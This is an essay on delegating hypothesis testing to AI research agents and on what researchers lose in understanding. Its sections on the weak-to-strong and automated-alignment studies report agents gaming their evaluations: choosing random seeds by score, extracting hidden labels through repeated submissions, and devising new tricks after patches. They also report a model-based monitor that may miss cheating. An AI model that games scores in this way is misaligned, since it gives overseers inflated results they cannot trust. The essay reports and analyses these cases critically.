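# Delegating hypothesis testing from human researchers to AI agents: what is gained and what is lost in understanding

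## What is handed over when an agent tests hypotheses

In empirical science, a researcher proposes an explanation or a prediction, sets up a situation in which it could fail, observes what happens, and uses the result to decide what to try next. For most of history, people did all of this themselves, with machines to help them measure and calculate. In the past few years, AI agents have taken over large parts of this cycle, especially in machine learning, where experiments are programs that output numbers.

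An AI agent is a language model with a goal and tools, which plans and acts over many steps without a person approving each one. The software around the model is simple. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, describe it as a loop that sends the model a prompt, runs any tool the model calls, adds the output to the conversation and repeats until a stopping condition is met. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, treats chat assistants and agents as points on a continuum of autonomy. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, set a threshold on that continuum, counting a system as an autonomous research agent if it picks the next action within at least one stage of research.

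In delegated search, people set a goal and agents work through a series of hypotheses, proposing and testing each one, then keeping or dropping it. People receive the outcome. This can be very fast, but someone who sees only the outcome may know that something works and have little idea why. How serious this is depends on what people used to learn by doing the tests themselves.

### What a hypothesis test is

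A hypothesis is a claim definite enough that an observation could count against it. Suppose an agronomist believes that a new fertiliser raises wheat yields. She marks out twenty pairs of neighbouring plots and tosses a coin to decide which plot in each pair gets the fertiliser. Her null hypothesis is that the fertiliser does nothing, in which case the treated plot should yield more in about half the pairs. Before the harvest, she decides to reject the null hypothesis if the treated plot yields more in at least fifteen of the twenty pairs.

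The significance level of her rule is the probability of rejecting the null when it is true, here about 2 per cent. The power is the probability of rejecting the null when there is an effect of a given size. If the fertiliser makes the treated plot win 80 per cent of the time, she has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If she had used ten pairs and required nine wins, the significance level would be about 1 per cent, but the power would fall to 38 per cent, so she would miss this fairly large effect more often than not.

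The tutorial *Null hypothesis significance testing* warns that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true; showing that there is no effect requires other methods, such as equivalence tests. A weak test that finds no effect provides very little evidence about whether the fertiliser works.

Much everyday research has no such rule. People change something, measure, and compare. The agent loop that drew the most attention in 2026 works the same way.

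### What a person learns at each step

Running the test is only one step in research, which divides roughly into seven: choosing the question, stating the hypothesis, designing the test, running it, examining the failures, interpreting the result and deciding what to try next.

To choose a question, the agronomist has to find out what her colleagues do not know and what measurement would tell them. Stating the hypothesis pushes her to think about a mechanism. If she thinks the fertiliser works by supplying nitrogen, then it should help less on soil that already has plenty, a prediction she did not set out to make. Designing the test makes her consider rival explanations. She pairs neighbouring plots because soil, shade and drainage vary across a field, and a difference in any of them could be mistaken for an effect of the fertiliser.

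By running the test, the researcher learns how noisy yields are and how her equipment goes wrong, much of which never reaches a paper. If the treated plots yield less than the untreated ones in one corner of the field, she has to work out whether her idea is wrong, the corner floods, or somebody applied the wrong treatment. People probably learn most about the limits of an idea from working through failures like this. To interpret the result, she has to fit it to everything else she believes about soil and plants. And by repeatedly deciding what to do next, she learns which ideas she has ruled out, which looked promising but failed, and which nobody has tried.

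None of this learning is automatic. A technician can tend plots for years without finding out why a fertiliser works, and waiting for results teaches people little. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory at Berkeley, makes this point in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* In his experience, people who wait three months for an answer disengage from the question, while people who get quick answers tend to ask different questions. So handing over the running of experiments might well help people learn more from the rest of the cycle, provided they still do that part.

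### One loop in detail: autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, software that lets an agent improve the training of a small language model overnight (Karpathy, 2026). He lists three files that matter. `prepare.py` supplies the data and computes the score, and nobody changes it. `train.py` contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may edit anything in it. `program.md` contains instructions in ordinary English, and the human owner edits it.

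The score is bits per byte on text that the model did not train on:

bits per byte = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each successive piece of text tᵢ, and B is the length of the text in bytes. A model that predicts the text better gets a lower score. Because length is counted in bytes, models that split text into different pieces can still be compared fairly.

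The agent then repeats the following:

1. Edit the training file.
2. Train the model for five minutes.
3. Compare the new score with the best score so far.
4. Keep the edit if the score is lower; otherwise restore the previous version.
5. Go back to the start.

A five-minute limit on each experiment allows about twelve an hour, or a hundred in a night. Because the limit is fixed, all edits tested on the same machine can be compared, whether the agent changed the size of the model or a single setting. As Karpathy points out, it also means that the search finds what works best in five minutes on that machine, and results from different machines can't be compared.

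Each pass tests a hypothesis of the form "this edit lowers the score". A "keep" requires only that s_new < s_best. The rule sets no significance level and does not require a second run to check whether the gain was luck.

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, describes a two-day run in which the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, or about 3 per cent. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11 per cent faster. I would put more weight on that speedup than on any single change the agent found.

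The search did not use the larger model, so the larger model's gain cannot come from tuning to the small one. But the gain is reported for all 20 changes combined, so it is unclear which of them caused it.

Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch was AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning models that large laboratories have done for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because autoresearch uses a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and can use the internet. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) used autoresearch to compare the two approaches. Classical algorithms consistently beat the agents when every method had to search the same fixed range of settings. Letting an agent edit the code directly narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with the leading models of early 2026.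 The best result came from combining a classical algorithm with an agent. On this sort of problem, more of the gain seems to come from trying many things than from having good ideas about what to try.

### What the log holds and what the owner sees

A research log is the step-by-step record of a search: its hypotheses, code, runs, outputs and decisions. How much of that an agent writes down depends on what its owner asks for. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, adapted Karpathy's loop to a problem in economics, combining 23 professional forecasts of euro-area growth into one forecast with the smallest possible error. These rows come from the log of one run, with the agent's shorthand put into plain words:

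| Experiment | Outcome | Error | Description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | keep | 1.5043 | the plain average of all the forecasts, as a starting point |
| 2 | keep | 1.4692 | the method Shin had assigned, tuned by leaving out one observation at a time |
| 3 | crash | none | the same with one setting changed, which stopped with an error |
| 4 | discard | 1.9556 | a variant with two settings tuned together over a coarse grid |
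| 138 | keep | 1.2533 | a blend, four-fifths the assigned kind of method and one-fifth a ridge regression |

The original notes are even terser. The one for experiment 4 reads "pelasso(lasso,eridge) 2D LOO CV coarse 30pt grid", from which a specialist can work out what the agent tried. The log shows that the agent abandoned this approach, but it gives no reason for expecting the experiment to work and doesn't explain why it did so badly. Across three runs, the agents carried out 661 experiments, of which they kept 149, discarded 504 and lost 8 to crashes.

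Shin had told the agent to find a way of tuning one particular method and not to combine it with others, but the same instructions encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled. Even this terse log shows that the agent was blending methods by experiment 138, which could not be seen from the final score alone. A "keep" in the log meant only that a method did well on the data used for the search. That run finished with an error 19 per cent below that of the simple average of the forecasts, but when Shin tried its method on data from 2017 to 2025, which the agent had never seen, the error was 9 per cent above that of the simple average.

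An owner who doesn't read the log sees much less. A programmer writing for O'Reilly, the technology publisher, left autoresearch running overnight on a rented machine. By morning the agent had run 40 experiments, of which it had kept 9 and discarded 28, while 3 had crashed. The model's loss had fallen by 5.9 per cent and its memory use had dropped from 44 gigabytes to 17. Then progress stopped, and the programmer began reading the logs to find out why. A linter, a program that tidies code automatically, had been changing one of the agent's training settings from 0.5 to 0.3 with each save. For about four hours the agent had proposed ideas and recorded plausible numbers for experiments that differed from the ones it had specified.

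This is the same kind of error as the agronomist's wrong bag of fertiliser, and it took a person reading the failures to find it. It's only one anecdote, though, and the programmer proposes three lines of code to check the file before each run. Software could catch some of the errors that people find by reading failures, and with less effort, once somebody knows to look for them.

Owners can also ask for a fuller record that includes the agent's stated reason for each experiment as well as its score. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent every research role in designing an unusual kind of image-recognition model, and it tested roughly a hundred hypotheses over about ten weeks. Before each experiment, the agent had to write down its motivation, any earlier work it was relying on, the exact change and the computing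 budget. Afterwards, it added the result and a short interpretation.

The same study shows how hard it is to say exactly what people have handed over. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine human interventions over the ten weeks, none of which involved picking a hypothesis or interpreting a result. But before the last phase they gave the agent a menu of five example directions, and it adapted all five. They also found that the agent strongly preferred small, safe changes. They attributed most of this to a rule they had written weeks earlier, which was to keep an edit only if it beat the current best, so people were still influencing what the agent tried next.

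### From DENDRAL to language-model agents

Machines took over parts of this work long before language models. Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Djerassi developed DENDRAL in 1965 to infer the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. As Ríos-García and colleagues recount, DENDRAL generated candidate structures, compared them with the spectrum and eliminated those that didn't match. Each inference followed an explicit rule, so a chemist who doubted the answer could check the steps and dispute a particular one. In the following decades, BACON searched for simple numerical laws relating two variables, also using rules that people had written.

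Ross King's group also automated the laboratory work. Its 2004 Robot Scientist formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. According to Ding and colleagues, its successor Adam, which the group reported in 2009, was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Adam recorded its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form so that other people could audit each claim, and King's group confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments.

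Language-model systems handle a wider range of tasks than earlier systems, but without their explicit rules. Sakana's AI Scientist, from 2024, generated ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and wrote up the results in a paper. Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin use agents that criticise one another's proposals, overseen by human experts. At the A-Lab, an agent interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments, while people set the direction and decide what to test. The lab's best-known early paper, from 2023, reported dozens of new materials. The journal later corrected it after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Jedlička thinks the scientist's role in such settings can shrink to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

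Roughly, the steps divide like this:

| Step | DENDRAL | Adam | autoresearch | Safdar and Saadeldin's agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the question | People | People | People | People |
| State the hypothesis | Program | Program | Agent | Agent |
| Design the test | People | Program | People fix the score and time limit | Agent, within a fixed workflow |
| Run it | People measure, program compares | Robot | Agent | Agent |
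| Read the failures | Program, by explicit rules | Program | Agent | Agent |
| Interpret the result | Chemists judge the proposed structure | Program, with human confirmation | Fixed keep-or-revert rule | Agent |
| Decide what to try next | People | Program | Agent | Agent, with some human steering |

By this count, Adam had already taken over nearly everything in 2009, but only in one narrow area of biology. Agents now work on a broader range of problems, and their reasoning is harder to inspect. A chemist could confirm which rule DENDRAL had applied, but when an agent writes a sensible reason beside every experiment, nobody can confirm in the same way that the reason produced the choice.

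### Knowledge and understanding

An owner who reads only the final result might know it without understanding it, a distinction philosophers have described fairly precisely. Duncan Pritchard, in work on the value of knowledge from around 2010, gives the example of a child whose house has burned down. A reliable adult tells the child that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child now knows by testimony why the house burned down, but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard argues that understanding is an achievement of the person who has it, and that being told the answer is not enough to produce it.

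Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) ties understanding to skill. Scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see its qualitative consequences without doing the exact calculation. Someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, since faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. On this account, a person acquires understanding partly by practice, which is a reason to care whether the researcher or the agent does the practising.

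Together, these ideas give a workable definition of understanding as a grasp of how and why something holds, which people show by explaining it, predicting from it and contesting it. In the overnight run on the rented machine, for example, the agent's biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of data the model processes before each adjustment. The programmer knew this from the log, and could also explain that it helped because smaller batches allow more adjustments in the same five minutes. This explanation implies that the gain might shrink or disappear without the time limit, which someone who knew only that the edit had survived would have no reason to expect.

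Scientists routinely rely on testimony. Nobody on a large physics experiment can check every detector, so each researcher relies on other people's work for beliefs they cannot check themselves. This epistemic dependence is a normal part of modern science. Usually, though, some colleague understands the part that the others take on trust and can answer their questions about it. When the search is delegated to an agent, there may be no person who understands that part.

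Whether this is a loss to science, and not just to the scientists, depends partly on what scientific progress is. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. On that view, twenty improvements that hold up are progress even if nobody can explain them. Finnur Dellsén argued in 2016 that science progresses by increasing understanding, meaning a grasp of how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. The twenty improvements then count for much less until somebody can use them to explain or predict something correctly.

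Disagreements about delegated search tend to be about how much of this understanding is worth giving up, and for what. Some people would let agents test hypotheses wherever the results can be checked, because they think a correct answer is valuable whoever finds it. Others would delegate only what researchers can still explain and contest, because they think findings must be understood as well as checked. Still others would let agents search widely, as long as they leave people a full record of the search, including the dead ends.

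## The case for handing over testing wherever results can be checked

Advocates of handing testing over to agents first point to a shortage of researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that their own field, AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has far more promising ideas than people to test them. Time that researchers spend on well-specified problems leaves less for vaguer, riskier questions that need human judgment, and a laboratory can start another hundred agents much more easily than it can hire another hundred researchers.

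On this view, people choose the question and the measure of success, and agents do the rest. This division of work suits outcome-gradable problems, which are research problems where a program can score the results by an agreed measure.

Handing over testing is most appealing where the answer matters more than how anyone reached it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring process behind 1.4 million deaths a year. Peltz picked two candidates based on the literature and his decades of experience, and Google's Co-Scientist agent picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to rank the agent above Peltz. But if either of the two successful drugs also works in patients, those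 patients will benefit as much as if a person had picked it.

In Peltz's search, the agent supplied only the hypotheses. Wen and colleagues handed over the testing too.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Their problem comes from the worry that if AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise work they can't fully judge. Researchers study a small version of this today, using a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger model in place of the system being supervised. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. The aim is to find a training method that lets the strong model outperform the weak one instead of copying its mistakes.

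In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that is right 70 per cent of the time has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

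Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The team then ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as agents, each with its own workspace. The agents could train models, post findings to a shared forum and copy one another's code. The correct labels stayed on a separate server, which scored the predictions an agent submitted and sent back a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With the illustrative figures above, a student trained with the researchers' best method would be right about 65 per cent of the time, and one trained with the agents' best method about 79 per cent.

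The comparison was uneven because the researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones, and because two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only about 112 hours. The result therefore doesn't show that an hour of an agent's work is worth more than an hour of a researcher's. The case for delegation doesn't depend on that, because it concerns how much research a laboratory can get done, and $18,000 is not much for a result like this.

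People also contributed more than the question and the score. The team gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals or reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To measure the crowding, the team sorted ideas into eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy:

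H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents working on nine different families give about 3.2 bits, and nine agents working on the same family give zero. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, the agents without hints still reached almost three times the human score but made much less progress than the agents with hints. More detailed direction did harm, because when the team prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full experiments instead of first running small ones to see whether an idea had promise.

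### How one discovered method works

Most of the agents' methods were simple and intuitive, but Wen and colleagues describe a few as alien. Their example is Overlap Density, which had a PGR of 0.75. It chooses which of the weak teacher's labels to use:

1. Run every training example through the strong model, before any training, and record the model's internal representation of it as a list of numbers. Examples that the model treats as similar get similar lists, so each example can be pictured as a point with neighbours.
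2. Give each example four marks. The first is higher if a simple classifier, fitted to other examples, can predict the teacher's label from the example's position. The second is the share of its neighbours to which the teacher gave the same label. The third is higher if the example lies in a crowded region. The fourth is highest when the teacher was fairly sure of its label but not certain, at a probability of about 0.89.
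3. Put the four marks on a common scale and add them up, with weights.
4. Keep the half of the examples with the highest totals, balanced between the two possible labels.
5. Train the strong model on that half, using the teacher's labels.

The strong model already groups similar examples together, so if the teacher labels one example differently from everything around it, that label is probably wrong. The fourth mark guards against labels given with very low confidence, which are probably guesses, and labels given with very high confidence, which may rest on a superficial shortcut.

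This explanation also suggests where the method should fail. If the teacher is wrong about a whole neighbourhood, its wrong labels will agree with each other and the method will keep them. A researcher who understands the method can look for such cases, even though an agent came up with the method.

Wen and colleagues understood all of the agents' ideas, and understanding and verifying them took far less time than coming up with them would have. Probably the best reply to the worry about lost understanding is that people can let agents do the search, then study the few results worth keeping. The team doesn't expect this to stay so easy, though. If agents optimise only for the score, they expect the ideas to be hard to verify, and science would then be "merely hill-climbing". They suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

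### What the score missed

A PGR of 0.97 on one set of chat data could reflect a good method or one that merely fits that data. The team therefore applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and coding problems, retuning only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

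These transfer results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents could send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, and some used the scores to pick random seeds. A seed fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, so runs of the same method with different seeds get slightly different scores. In the most extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation, and repeated the process, so some of the apparent progress in each round was luck.

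Agents also extracted correct labels from the server by changing one answer, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score rose. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program. Running a program is a sensible way to check it, but it doesn't help in learning to supervise a system that is smarter than its supervisor.

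The team caught and disqualified these entries, but no one on it had predicted them. When the team patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and did the same things.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the improvement was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 in the search, well below the best method's 0.97. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how the best method would have done. The team attributes the result to how it extracted preferences from the larger model, for which it tried only one simple approach, but it also concludes that agents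 tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. I think this is right, and it complicates the case for delegation. To block the most-common-answer trick, someone has to know it is possible, and people learn such things by working closely with data and watching experiments go wrong. Researchers will have to spend some of the time that delegation saves on this kind of work.

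### Better checks on ten problems

Anthropic's next attempt had much better evaluations. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, here meaning caving to a user's stated belief. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Every method got about half an hour of training on one processor.

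For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't score well by neglecting one benchmark. They never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark was hidden from them entirely. Before each run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. The system then froze the paper so that the agent couldn't change the explanation to fit the result.

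The best methods closed 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy, the lowest figure, and 96 per cent for reward hacking, the highest. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Compared with the first study's results, this is much stronger evidence that agents can find methods that work beyond the data they searched on.

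The comparison with people should be read more cautiously, because the human researchers never got to see a result and try again. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures the researchers worked on. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, against 20 per cent for the human proposals. But that compares the winning methods from long searches with the average of six people's single attempts. The agents' best method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

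Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of about 150 methods also inflates the agents' score. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by luck with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it was.

Thirty runs in which agents started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own. This suggests that people can hand over the choice of approach as well as the testing, at least on problems like these. The agents still depended heavily on human research. All the runs began with a review of the published literature, and 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

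A monitor found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent had re-run the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that the agents were also inclined to overlook.

The check for side effects was weaker. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, which it measured with three standard tests. On the test of following instructions, models trained with the winning methods scored lower than the untrained models for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed because the check used only 200 questions and could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agronomist would have had the same problem with only ten pairs of plots. If the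 methods had no effect on this ability, the chance of all ten scores dropping would be about one in a thousand, assuming the runs were independent. That assumption is only roughly true because some runs share a starting model. The agents' methods probably did weaken the ability to follow instructions somewhat, and the score the agents were optimising did not penalise that loss.

Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65 per cent of the gap, a striking result for about 2,400 training examples, while the released model closed 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the score comes from the same kind of automated audit that the agent was optimising, covers only the ten failures, and does not show whether the gains would survive further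 training.

### Fields where checking is slow

In both studies, a test took minutes or hours and a program could score the result. Google DeepMind calls agents "conjecture machines" because they have made hypotheses easy to produce, while refuting them is still slow and expensive in most sciences. AlphaEvolve, its agent for searching large sets of possible solutions, can rank candidate materials by a computed score, but a chemist still has to make the top-ranked catalyst and measure it. Robotic laboratories help in some fields, but they are expensive and don't make cells grow faster.

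José Penadés's group at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Given the same problem, Co-Scientist produced five explanations in two days and ranked the group's own unpublished one first. Seeing that list at the start would have saved the group years, but they would still have had to decide whether to test the top-ranked explanation first, and to do the experiments.

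"Wherever results can be checked" covers less of science than it might seem to, because many checks are slow. People can let agents test everything and look at what survives if a program can do each check in five minutes. But when a check takes a laboratory a year, somebody has to choose which of the agents' hypotheses to test, and it's hard to choose well without understanding them. Google DeepMind accepts this, and wants agents to show their reasoning instead of only giving answers.

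Mathematics is the main exception, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Even there, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", with breakthroughs arriving faster than people can review them. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and choose the next questions.

### Relying on other people's evidence

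Supporters of delegation can point out that scientists already routinely depend on one another for knowledge. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the classic account of this, Hardwig (1985) argues that person B has good reasons to believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe it. B doesn't need A's evidence, and may not even be able to understand it.

Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One of five groups then spent about 60 more analysing a third of the data. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or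 the knower is the whole community. If either counts as knowledge, it seems arbitrary to deny that a researcher can gain knowledge by relying on an agent's tests.

But Hardwig requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a claim just by citing other people who believe it. When an agent does the work, it is less clear who that is.

A supporter could answer that whoever checks the result can vouch for it. The researchers who tried the agents' best method on mathematics and code had direct evidence that it worked there, and other people can rely on them as they would on any other researchers. That seems correct to me, but these researchers can vouch only for what they checked, which is that the method works on those problems. They may know nothing about the hundreds of experiments that led to it.

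Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that a deeper problem is the lack of accountability. On a common view, scientists can depend on work they can't inspect only if they trust the people who did it, and trust makes sense only towards someone who can be held accountable. An opaque AI system can't be held accountable, so scientists can't rely on its work on the basis of trust.

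Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies that scientists need such a system to be reliable but don't need to trust it. His example is AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes by a process that people can't follow. He argues that relying on it is reasonable if trustworthy researchers have properly carried out empirical tests that establish its reliability for the purpose at hand, and that dependence on AI then raises no new problem. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* objects that human experts, unlike an opaque system, can be questioned, and that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding.

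The argument from AlphaFold2 is also hard to extend to agents. AlphaFold2 does the same task every time, so its record on proteins with known shapes is good evidence of how it will do on the next protein. An agent running a search faces a new problem each time and may solve it in a new way. Wen and colleagues' second method worked on mathematics but did harm on code, so success in one domain didn't predict success in the other. Researchers therefore have to meet Ortmann's standard for each finding, rather than once for the agent. They don't always meet it even for AlphaFold. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, observes that researchers mostly take its predictions at face value and build on them, and run experiments only much later.

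### Opaque ideas and independent tests

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, makes the argument most relevant to delegated search. He uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show those ideas are right. It doesn't matter if a chemist gets a hypothesis from a dream, as long as experiments support it. Duede thinks the same holds for a hypothesis from an opaque neural network, if scientists justify it "by means distinct from those used to produce it".

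One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for chance. This suggested that the link was real. By checking which inputs affected the predictions most, they narrowed the search to three geometric quantities, from which they formed a conjecture. They found counterexamples, revised it and proved a theorem:

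|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, the slope comes from the three quantities, vol and inj are two other geometric measurements, and c is a constant. The proof does not use the network, so anyone who doubts the theorem can check the proof without knowing how the network worked.

In delegated search, the agent both proposes the idea and tests it, so whether Duede's condition holds depends on the test. In Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent can't change the program that computes the score, which makes the test look distinct from whatever produced the idea. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents used the scores the server returned to choose seeds, extract labels and decide what to try next, so the server helped produce the hypothesis, although it had looked just as separate. The same thing happens in any long search that keeps whatever scores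 best, even when the agent doesn't cheat. That is probably why the forecasting method that Shin's agent found lost to the simple average on new data.

Duede's argument therefore still holds when testing is delegated to an agent, if the results are checked against something the agent could not use in its search. The hidden benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study meet his condition, and Wen and colleagues' tests on mathematics and code mostly do, but a score that an agent has consulted hundreds of times does not.

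In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi uses the same distinction to reach a stricter rule. He would allow opaque AI to generate ideas but not to test or justify them, because he thinks the methods that justify a scientific claim have to be transparent. Taken literally, this rules out delegated testing. But an agent's experiment is usually a program that other people can read and run again. They may never know why the agent chose that experiment, but they can see how it produced its result, which they can't do for an AlphaFold prediction.

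Even when results can be checked, researchers have to find the time to check them. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) argues that AI systems produce more than human reviewers can evaluate, and that the justifications they write may not reflect how they reached a result. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote 1,601 short papers. Each experiment was open to inspection, but there were too many for any person to inspect them all. A copy of Claude compared the papers with the code.

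Even with a perfect independent test, delegated search would differ from Duede's examples in how much the researchers learn. The mathematicians formed the conjecture themselves, found the cases that broke it and worked out the proof, so they learned a good deal about knots. Someone who delegates all of that can meet Duede's condition by testing the method on a single untouched set of data and still have no idea why it works.

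## The case for delegating only what researchers can still explain

A researcher who hands over a whole search and then tests the winning method on fresh data knows that the method works. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that science should aim for more than this. They assume that AI systems are more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of research. Many warnings about AI in science rest on mistakes that later models may stop making, and Heidari and Mohseni want a case for limits that would still hold after those improvements.

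Heidari and Mohseni ask readers to imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never gives a reason. It might supply a vaccine against a new virus or the structure of a protein. They think people should use its answers. But nobody could explain why the vaccine works, or carry on the research if the oracle disappeared.

### What the limits are for

Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding of the world", in service of human ends and values. Understanding is collective when many people share it. None of them has to grasp everything, as long as together they can check and contest what the community believes. Understanding is durable when each generation of researchers passes it on, including the skills that nobody can fully write down. Human ends are part of the aim because facts alone don't settle which parts of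 the world are worth understanding.

On this account, understanding consists of three abilities. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim and its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it. Capability retention is the community's ability to keep doing the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

The programmer who left autoresearch running overnight could explain why smaller batches helped, which shows comprehension, and caught the linter's interference by reading the logs, which shows critical assessment. But a programmer who delegated every such search for five years might lose the ability to run one. Heidari and Mohseni think people can often still comprehend results they did not produce, but more easily lose the ability to assess results critically and to run a search themselves.

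They value understanding partly for its own sake. Kempes and Krakauer make a similar case in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), noting that more people play chess than ever, although engines beat everyone, and that Swiss watchmakers recovered from the arrival of quartz by making ever more intricate mechanical watches. These comparisons explain why people might still want to do science, but they are a poor argument for publicly funding it, because a slow search for a drug, unlike a slow watch, might harm people.

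The other reasons are more practical. People who understand what they rely on can anticipate and correct its failures, including those of the AI systems themselves. And a society can only decide together what to do if its members can contest claims from experts or machines.

A community can lose these abilities while its power over nature grows. According to Heidari and Mohseni, Evans and Duede worry in "After science" (*Science*, 2025) that AI lets people control nature faster than they come to understand it. This is consistent with Duede's earlier defence of opaque networks, which concerned justifying claims rather than understanding them. An agronomist who knows only that a treatment raises yields can keep applying it, but she can't predict which soils it would fail on, and if yields drop one year she won't know what to change.

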